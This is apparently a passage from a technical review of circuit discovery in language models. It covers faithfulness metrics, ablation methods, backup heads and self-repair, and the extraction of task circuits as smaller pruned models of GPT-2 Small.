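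Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of this variation is harmless. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, to rule out the explanation that a circuit chosen for its average performance suits some prompts better than others. The scores still varied greatly. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the full model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%.

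They attribute the extreme values to dividing by the full model's logit difference. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, the score is 5,000%, although the two outputs are nearly the same. In their experiments, extreme percentages usually came from prompts where the full model's logit difference was close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They still consider faithfulness useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

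This explains the outliers well, but it seems a weaker explanation for a 50-point spread in the middle half of the prompts. It is also less reassuring to someone who wants to use the circuit, because when the full model barely prefers "Mary", a small absolute error is enough to change the answer to "John". The share of prompts on which the answer changes would be more informative than the average percentage or its spread.

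### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct test to settle these disagreements, because the ablation helps determine what the circuit has to do. Their main example is X-Proportion, a tiny transformer made with Tracr, so its program is known exactly. It reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

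The model uses the edge from its input to its attention head only for the position of each character. Resample ablation replaces the signal on this edge with the signal from another string. The new signal carries the same position information, so the model works as before and the edge does not need to be in the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information and the model fails, so the edge has to be in the circuit.

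Both circuits are correct for their own test. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other search methods and scored all three against the edges needed under zero ablation. But the methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to work with edges, as ACDC does, and scored all three against the edges needed under resample ablation. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

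In the IOI task, mean ablation also keeps whatever is constant across the sentences, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Under zero ablation, it also has to compute that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation based on which of these tasks the circuit is meant to explain.

A circuit that runs alone must either do the whole job or use stored constants in place of the missing information. Wang and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's 87% score using constants averaged separately for each template, so a standalone version that relied on those constants would need to know which of the 15 templates a user's sentence followed.

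### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Faithfulness scores that depend on the test could still be useful if they rank circuits correctly, since someone with 30 candidate circuits mainly needs to know which is best. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size.

They used four tasks in ordinary trained models, namely IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym. They added ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain known circuits. For each circuit, they calculated two numbers:

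- **Faithfulness** came from 100 validation prompts. It was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
- **Held-out agreement** came from 100 different prompts. It was the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model, including the full model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid year.

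Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has lower held-out agreement. The two circuits should be the same size because a larger one may do better simply by keeping more of the model.

They first used no search algorithm. They took previously published circuits, swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit, and compared the results. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of circuits on the four tasks in ordinary models. The error rate could be much higher under other ablations. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the better faithfulness score had held-out agreement about 26 percentage points lower on average.

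Next, they ran four search methods 30 times on each task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They compared circuits only if the same method had found them for the same task. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks in ordinary models. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points of held-out agreement are lost, on average, by choosing the better-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

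| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resample ablation, KL faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Other measures were only slightly better. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for a similar measure based on probabilities.

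Faithfulness under resample ablation is still informative, since a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half the pairs. Most of its mistakes also lead to only small losses in accuracy. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two percentage points is one or two answers, and another sample of prompts might reverse some of these rankings. Some disagreement between faithfulness and accuracy is also inevitable, because a small shift in probabilities can change an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged. The losses of 12 points for Edge-SP and 26 points for the edited Greater-Than circuits, both under zero ablation, are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

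### Restoring the full model's signals

Geng and colleagues suggest a cause they call context distortion, in which ablation gives the components inside a circuit unfamiliar inputs. A circuit may score well because it handles these inputs, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's answers.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits in which faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts and held-out agreement differed by at least half a percentage point. They restored some of the full model's original signals on connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated faithfulness. They chose the connections at random, restoring 5% to 80% of the available groups, and made up to 50 attempts per pair. An attempt counted as a success only if the same connections also corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts.

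This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically a single group of 17 connections. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings, particularly where such a small change corrected them. The evidence is weaker where most of the signals were restored, because the circuits then relied heavily on the full model. With 50 random attempts, some close rankings would probably also have changed by chance. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a better way to score circuits, since the restored signals may contain information that a circuit could not compute by itself.

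Geng and colleagues calculated held-out agreement on masked models with resample ablation, so even the "better" circuit in each pair ran with signals from the full model on other prompts. The study therefore does not show which circuit would be better if deployed alone. If everything outside the circuit were to be replaced with zeros, the score under zero ablation might be a better guide than held-out agreement under resample ablation. The high misranking rates in the last column of the table would then mean that the two conditions favour different circuits, so researchers should choose a circuit under the condition in which it will run.

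A circuit that experts regard as a good explanation can also agree poorly with the full model. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed on only 34% of held-out prompts. The published IOI circuit agreed on 99%, though all of its prompts put the names in the same order.

### How the target and the search change the circuit

A circuit's size depends on how faithful it must be. Elimadi measured this in a copy of GPT-2 Small that had received some further ordinary training. On IOI, circuits found with EAP-IG needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000, about half of the model's 32,491 edges, to reach 95%. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the exact requirements could be somewhat lower. This evidence suggests that a small fraction of a model can roughly reproduce its behaviour on a task, but that a close match requires much more of the model.

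The faithfulness target can change which of two models appears simpler. Elimadi compared this model with a copy trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input encodings. The ordinary model's circuit was smaller at 70% faithfulness (512 edges against 1,000) but larger at 95% (16,000 against 2,000).

The search procedure also affects which edges the circuit includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC repeatedly on the copying task with fresh examples of the same kind. On average, two circuits shared about 79% of their combined edges in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 38% in the largest (1.4 billion). Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three. The circuits still appeared to do the same computation, and in all but the smallest model, the edges common to most of them recovered at least 99% of their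 performance.

Changing the search method made a greater practical difference. In the models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so it can return a set that doesn't connect into a working circuit. But in the study by Geng and colleagues, EAP-IG circuits for IOI agreed with the full model on 98% of held-out prompts, compared with 95% for ACDC circuits. We can't assume that either method will work well on a new task without testing it.

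Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error. They repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets in GPT-2 Small and two models with about a billion parameters, and also varied the prompt wording, the corruption and how they combined scores. Small changes often produced very different circuits. This was partly due to the models themselves, since the effect of each edge varied greatly from prompt to prompt even when they measured it exactly.

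Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples with a better formula for scoring edges, but circuits for differently worded prompts still differed. These differences can also affect performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that both circuits remained faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants.

A claim that two models share a circuit can depend on how ties between components are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step of a mathematical proof. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, and measured the overlap between the ten most important attention heads in each circuit. The overlap was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many heads had equal scores, and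 the software had broken ties by list order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Other findings were more stable. For example, the ranking of models with different training histories by circuit size stayed the same across repeated extractions.

Many circuits can do the same task. This matters for safety, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a working tool, because two circuits with equal scores may contain different components and so retain different abilities. Findings from inspecting one circuit would not carry over to another that a later search returned for the same task.

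### Faithfulness without borrowed signals

Researchers can test a circuit under conditions closer to deployment. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports one score for a circuit that receives signals from a corrupted prompt and another for a circuit with the rest of the model removed. It also reports results for several kinds of ablation, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

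Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits typically fail when zeros replace the borrowed signals, so they used a search method that trains the mask with zeros from the start. They also penalised overlap to find out how different two successful circuits could be. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, they found two circuits that each scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the test prompts. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

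This is better evidence for a standalone circuit than a high score under resample ablation, because the circuits worked without any signals from another prompt. It does not show that either circuit would be usable as a product. The full set of weights was still present, and the accuracy measure compares only the two names, so it would miss cases where the circuit rated a third word above both.

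## Completeness: the backup parts a circuit leaves out

A circuit can match the full model perfectly and still leave out parts that the model uses for the task, because other parts duplicate them. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two criteria besides faithfulness. A complete circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task, and a minimal circuit contains no other parts.

### Removing the same parts from both

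Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit ablated. C \ K stands for the circuit after researchers also ablate some set K of its parts. The circuit is complete if, for every possible K, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. If the full model copes much better than the circuit with the loss of the same parts, it must contain something useful that the circuit lacks.

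Suppose heads A and B both find the right name, and a later component needs the signal from only one of them. The logit difference is 4 if either head works and 0 if neither does. A circuit with only head A has a logit difference of 4, so its faithfulness is 100%. But ablating A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the full model's stays at 4 because it still has B. The incompleteness score is 4, the highest possible in this example.

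Minimality requires that for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other parts for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is there to protect backups. In a circuit with both heads, ablating A alone changes nothing, and the same is true of B, so a simpler test would call both superfluous. If B is already out, however, ablating A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. The circuit with both heads is therefore complete and minimal.

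A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K (2²⁶), so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave low incompleteness scores. The researchers then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that most increased the score, and reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but only by coincidence. The smaller circuit without backup heads was about as faithful, but even random sets showed it was incomplete.

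The 26-head circuit did better on minimality. Every head affected the logit difference for some choice of K, although some changed it by only about 1% of the full model's value.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the output. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads doing the copying and called the eight with the strongest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these closely resemble name movers. Two copy both names equally, and the other two favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

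Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured it on their own IOI prompts, using zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Full model | Without the name movers |
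|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight backups that Gong and colleagues credit with the repair seem to provide only about half of the direct compensation by attention heads. The backups' contribution nearly triples, rising by 1.11, but the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16.

Some of the rest probably comes from heads that lower the right answer's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe how this works in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If researchers ablate the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has done the early component's job.

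Layer normalisation also contributes to self-repair, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining signals larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, even when only one head was ablated at a time. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

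Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on factual prompts. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, and its cause remains uncertain.

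The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They vary the strength λ of an important component's signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). Within this range, they find that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

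contribution = a + γλ

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens. This relationship is already present in the undamaged model, and ablation only moves the component along its line. On a true-or-false task in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

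Data from Gong and colleagues fit this account. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and measured how much logit difference the model lost when they also ablated a backup head. The average loss rose almost linearly, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them removed. Backups may therefore matter on prompts where the name movers respond weakly, as well as when the name movers fail completely.

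### Looking for backups after removing the main parts

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a known set of main heads, here the three name movers. It ablates every other head twice, once in the full model and once in the model without the main heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without the main heads) − E(effect of ablating u in the full model)

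E measures how strongly an ablation disturbs the model's output. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of word i, and pᵢ is the probability that the full model gives that word, then

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

averaged over prompts. Subtracting the mean v̄ is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

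They also prove that standard measurements on the full model can miss a backup completely. Consider a model with

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is a push towards the right answer. The value of q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not. The backup's activation b is normally 1, and ablation sets it to 0. Another head, n, also has an activation of 1 but has no effect on the output.

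When the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient for b is zero. The same is true of the irrelevant head n, so any score based on a head's own activation, gradient and individual ablation effect must rate the two heads equally. Once the main heads are gone, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes the whole push towards the right answer, while ablating n still does nothing.

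Gong and colleagues tested how well the method ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that scores heads in the full model. Measuring the effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, worse than chance.

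Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. The proof also does not rule out other measurements on the full model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' activity gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

There is better evidence that the eight selected heads take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues fixed these heads' outputs at their values from the undamaged model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads instead.

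Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. These scores come from a single test of how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed, which is much less demanding than searching for the worst possible K, as Wang and colleagues did. A low score also does not prove that the circuit contains the right heads, since the ranking based only on effects after removal reached 0.18 with just one known backup in its top eight.

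### Three statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid the search over sets K. They propose three tests of whether a circuit has the properties that an ideal one should have:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues accept anything from 40% to 60%. A circuit that is always slightly better than the model fails.
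- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit from the model, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score on the same prompts. Any relationship means that information relevant to the task survives outside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

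They tested two circuits built into models with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

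The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which failed every test, are the only ones from GPT-2 Small. The induction and Python documentation circuits come from toy transformers. Even so, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so the searches had found something real. Passing the equivalence or independence test is limited evidence, because it means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

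The IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test but failed Shi and colleagues'. About 20% of its edges could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit. Some of these edges may be useless. But Shi and colleagues' test removes an edge while leaving all the others in place, so both edges in a redundant pair would also appear unnecessary. Trimming a circuit until it passes could therefore remove its backups.

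### Keeping an ability and deleting one

The smallest circuit that can do a task is generally not the smallest set of parts whose removal stops the model from doing it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this by dividing circuits into logic gates. At an OR gate, any one of several inputs is enough, as with heads A and B. At an AND gate, all the inputs are necessary. To preserve the task, a circuit needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. To disable the task, it is enough to delete one input to each AND gate, but every input to each OR gate has to go. (Where inputs simply add up, both aims require all of them.)

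Most search methods find the parts to preserve by corrupting signals in a working model. They therefore tend to keep one input to an OR gate and discard the others, as ACDC did with two interchangeable heads. Methods that estimate each edge separately, such as EAP, can miss every input, because corrupting any single one has no effect. Chen, Yang and their co-authors recommend also starting from a corrupted run and restoring one signal at a time. This reveals every input to an OR gate, because restoring any one of them brings back the output.

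Incompleteness is not necessarily a fault in a deployed circuit. The name movers are not ablated in deployment, so a circuit without backups can work as long as its remaining parts do. But if an engineer later prunes the circuit further or stores its weights less precisely, damage that the full model would have compensated for may cause wrong answers.

The backups may also be needed for other inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backup heads sometimes copy names in more general text, even when nothing is ablated. They are backups only on the IOI prompts, so an engineer who leaves them out may be deleting the heads that copy names in other sentences.

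Incompleteness is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by finding and deleting its circuit. Without the three name movers, GPT-2 Small keeps 89% of its logit difference on IOI. When Gong and colleagues also removed the eight known backups, the logit difference fell by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects. About half of the logit difference still remained, and accuracy was still 71%. They warn that self-repair can lead to false claims that a behaviour has gone.

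Extracting a circuit for a wanted task deletes the rest of the model, including any backups outside the circuit. But a head kept for the wanted task could also be a backup for an unwanted one. Tests on the full model might not reveal this, because the head would become important for the unwanted ability only after the extraction had removed the main parts. The engineer therefore has to test the extracted circuit itself for unwanted abilities.

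## Cutting a circuit out as a smaller standalone model

Almost all the circuits described so far ran inside the full model. Turning one into a smaller model requires deleting the weights outside it. Whether the circuit still works afterwards depends largely on what replaced the signals from outside it during the search.

### From ablation to deletion

A zeroed output adds nothing to the residual stream, so zero ablation has the same effect as deleting the component. Under mean ablation, the engineer can delete the component's weights and store its average output as a constant, which the model adds at the same point. In GPT-2 Small, the constant is a list of 768 numbers, and the constants for deleted heads in the same layer can be summed into one list. If the engineer averages separately for each position in the prompt, the model needs one list per position and works only on prompts with the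 same layout.

Deleting a head takes some care, because software normally computes all the heads in a layer at once with large shared matrices. García-Carrasco and colleagues use the fact that the layer's output is a sum with one term per head:

output = h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + h₁₂W₁₂

Here hᵢ is the result head i computes, and Wᵢ is the block of the output matrix that writes this result to the residual stream. Deleting head i removes Wᵢ and the three blocks that compute the head's queries, keys and values (the numbers that determine where it attends and what it copies). The other heads' blocks do not change.

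Resample ablation is not equivalent to deletion, because the corrupted prompt usually contains most of the original. A corrupted IOI prompt may differ only in the second "John". The signals outside the circuit then still carry "Mary", the first "John" and the rest of the sentence, and the circuit only has to supply what depends on the repeated name. Most of the model lies outside the circuit, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out, so most of the computation runs on the corrupted prompt. Deleting the components outside the circuit removes all of that information. García-Carrasco and colleagues report "disastrous results" from simply deleting everything outside a circuit found by existing search methods.

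An engineer could store the signals from one fixed prompt and reuse them for every input. These would be constants, as averages are, and would need a separate test.

A deleted part can also be replaced with more than a constant. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026), a paper on compressing large language models, replaces each removed attention or MLP layer with a constant that restores its average output and a small linear map that approximates the variation around that average. The linear map keeps some information about the input but adds weights.

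### Counting the weights

The saving from a deletion depends on which components go. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position, each head works with 64, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Leaving out small terms, the counts are:

- one attention head: 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights
- one MLP layer: 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights
- all 144 heads: 28,311,552 weights
- all 12 MLP layers: 56,623,104 weights

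The attention heads and MLP layers have about 85 million weights in total. One MLP layer has as many weights as 24 heads, so a model with only two heads and all 12 MLP layers still has about 57 million of these weights, or 67%. Cutting only heads can remove at most a third of the weights.

These figures exclude the tables that encode the input tokens and score the possible next ones, because García-Carrasco and colleagues regard them as lookup tables that should stay intact. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole model's size as 124.5 million weights, so the tables account for almost a third of it.

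Deleting edges saves no weights if the components at both ends remain, and it makes the model slower. All components normally read the same running sum of earlier outputs, so removing one output from a single component's input means computing a separate sum for that component.

Haider and colleagues counted how many components the edge-based methods fully disconnect. On IOI, EAP removed 96.7% of the edges in GPT-2 Small but left 116 of the 144 heads and all 12 MLP layers in use. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning removed 94.8% of the edges and left 82 heads and all the MLP layers in use. Deleting the 62 heads it disconnected would remove about 12 million weights, or 14% of the 85 million.

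### The extraction algorithm

García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore search over components. Their algorithm takes the full model f, a threshold α, and two sets of prompts for the task. It uses the first set to calculate averages and the second, the validation set, to measure damage. The user also chooses between zero and mean ablation, and decides whether MLP layers may go or only heads. The algorithm then works as follows:

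1. It makes a copy of the full model, called g, and goes to the last layer.
2. It takes one head in this layer and makes a temporary version of g, called g′, in which the head is ablated. Under mean ablation, the head's average output on the first set of prompts takes the place of its signal.
3. It runs the models on the validation prompts and calculates KL(f ‖ g′) − KL(f ‖ g), the extra divergence from the full model that this ablation causes.
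4. If the result is below α, it deletes the head from g for good and, under mean ablation, leaves the constant in its place. Otherwise the head stays.
5. It repeats this for the other heads in the layer. If MLP layers may go, it then tests the layer's MLP in the same way.
6. It moves back one layer at a time until it has tested the first layer, and returns g.

The search applies the same rule as ACDC, but to components instead of edges. GPT-2 Small has 156 components, so the search takes at most 156 tests, compared with tens of thousands for edges. The result is a less precise explanation because it doesn't show which of the remaining components depend on each other, but García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest running an edge search on the smaller model afterwards.

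They also describe their work as the first to base pruning on mechanistic interpretability. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) had already deleted parts of a language model for one task without retraining. It scored each neuron by its contribution to the answers on that task and deleted the lowest-scoring share in each layer.

### Results on three tasks

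García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the algorithm on GPT-2 Small with IOI, Greater-Than and an acronym task, in which the model has to complete a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with the last letter, "O". They used 150 prompts for IOI and 250 for each of the other two tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. The results below all use mean ablation.

| Task | MLP layers | Accuracy | Change from full model (points) | Weights removed | Hand-found heads kept |
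|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | all kept | 99.9% | +9.3 | 32.9% | 20.0% |
| Acronyms | some deleted | 78.6% | −12.0 | 63.7% | 40.0% |
| IOI | all kept | 100% | +2.9 | 28.7% | 57.4% |
| IOI | some deleted | 96.5% | −1.7 | 72.3% | 35.7% |
| Greater-Than | all kept | 100% | 0.0 | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Greater-Than | some deleted | 99.8% | −0.1 | 82.8% | 25.0% |

These models run without the deleted weights or a second prompt, so they are much better evidence that a circuit can work on its own than any score from a masked model. With all MLP layers in place, a few heads are enough for Greater-Than and acronyms, and one of the acronym models had only two. The smaller IOI model has 23.5 million weights, so it can include fewer than five of the 12 MLP layers.

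Deleting MLP layers hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. The effect is negligible for Greater-Than and small for IOI, but the smaller acronym models get more than one letter in five wrong. One of them, with three heads and six MLP layers, reached 83.6%. At low thresholds the algorithm deletes only heads. As the threshold rises, it begins deleting MLP layers, and the model's size drops abruptly.

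When the embedding tables are counted, the reduction for Greater-Than falls from 82.8% to about 56% of the whole model, and the reduction for IOI falls from 72.3% to about 49%. One could probably save more by also deleting the table entries for tokens that never occur in the task.

Zero ablation did much worse. On acronyms, it produced usable models only up to a reduction of about 20%, and accuracy quickly fell to zero beyond that. Results also varied more between runs with the same threshold. García-Carrasco and colleagues blame the unfamiliar inputs that zeros give to later components. The algorithm then has to keep many heads that contribute only a roughly constant signal.

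A search that learns the whole mask at once can find a circuit that works with the removed parts set to zero, at least by one measure. Haider and colleagues tested DiscoGP, an earlier method that removes edges and individual weights under zero ablation. Its IOI circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on 93% of prompts, but its KL divergence from the full model was 6.7, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning under resample ablation. A divergence of 6.7 means the circuit made the full model's likely words about 800 times less probable on geometric average, so it would be of little use for producing text.

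The IOI accuracy in the table seems to require the model to rank the right name above other words as well as above the other name. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't define the measure, but they report that some small comparison models scored about 2%, while guessing between two names would give about 50%.

### The speed figures

The reported savings in time are much larger than the savings in weights. The acronym model with all its MLP layers lost 33% of its weights, but García-Carrasco and colleagues report that its running time fell by 84%, to 1.56 milliseconds. For the smallest Greater-Than model, the time fell by 88%, to 0.94 milliseconds. They don't explain how they timed the full model, but the percentages imply that it took about 9.5 milliseconds for acronyms, 7.3 for IOI and 8.1 for Greater-Than.

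The deletion alone is unlikely to explain the acronym figure. The extracted model still runs all 12 MLP layers and the final step that scores every possible next token. If these take at most 1.56 milliseconds there, they should take no longer in the full model. The attention layers would then have to account for at least 84% of the full model's time, despite having only a third of the weights. *Accurate Sublayer Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite balance in larger models, where removing one MLP layer saves as much time as removing two attention layers.

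One possible explanation is that the full model ran on slower software. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a research library that can intercept a model's internal signals, and they say the hooks for doing so slow it down. Another possible explanation is that a graphics processor running such a small model spends most of its time starting operations, and an attention layer needs more operations than an MLP layer.

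Measured speedups are more modest on bigger models. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, produced 97 tokens per second at full size and about 160 after several methods had cut it to roughly half, which reduces the time per token by about 40%. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that removing 30% of the same model made it at most 1.41 times as fast, a time reduction of at most 29%. An engineer who extracts a circuit can probably expect time to fall about in proportion to size, or somewhat less. Removing whole layers helps more than removing a few heads from each, because a graphics processor computes a layer's heads in parallel, so having fewer of them saves little time.

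### What the accuracy figures can hide

A model can score 100% on the Greater-Than task by always answering "99", because the starting years in the prompts end in 02 to 98. García-Carrasco and colleagues believe this happened in some runs with zero ablation, where accuracy jumped to 100% with about half of the weights removed, and again when almost none were left.

The models in the table are probably better than one that always answers "99", since the algorithm compares them with the full model's probabilities, and always answering "99" would produce a large KL divergence. But García-Carrasco and colleagues do not report the final divergence, and accuracy alone cannot show that the models are better. Haider and colleagues try to block the shortcut by counting only answers more than ten years after the start. This does little, because 99 still counts for every starting year up to 88. The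 KL term in their training objective is a better safeguard.

The IOI test has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, but García-Carrasco and colleagues used only one: "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The answer is always the second name, so a model that copied the word after "and" would score 100% without identifying which name occurs twice. The results don't show that the extracted models do this, but the search would not prevent it. The constants come from prompts of the same kind, so they can carry anything those prompts share. A deployed model can legitimately use this information, since the constants are part of the model, but the 96.5% accuracy was measured only on sentences built on that template.

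The accuracy figures also appear to come from the same validation prompts used to choose which components to keep, so they may be slightly too high.

Another reason for caution is that the extracted models keep only 20% to 57% of the heads in the circuits researchers found by hand. They keep at most 6% of the heads outside those circuits. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that some of the missing heads contribute very little, and that two or three of the eight heads in the acronym circuit can recover almost all of its performance. Other missing heads may matter under resample ablation but have an output so steady that a constant can replace it.

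Both reasons are plausible, and either would be a problem for someone who hopes to rely on published explanations, though not for someone who only wants correct answers. The smaller IOI model lacks about two thirds of the heads that Wang and colleagues described, so their description does not fit it. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that their models are easier to understand because they are small and focused on one task. They compare the remaining heads with earlier findings but do not work out how any extracted model produces its answers.

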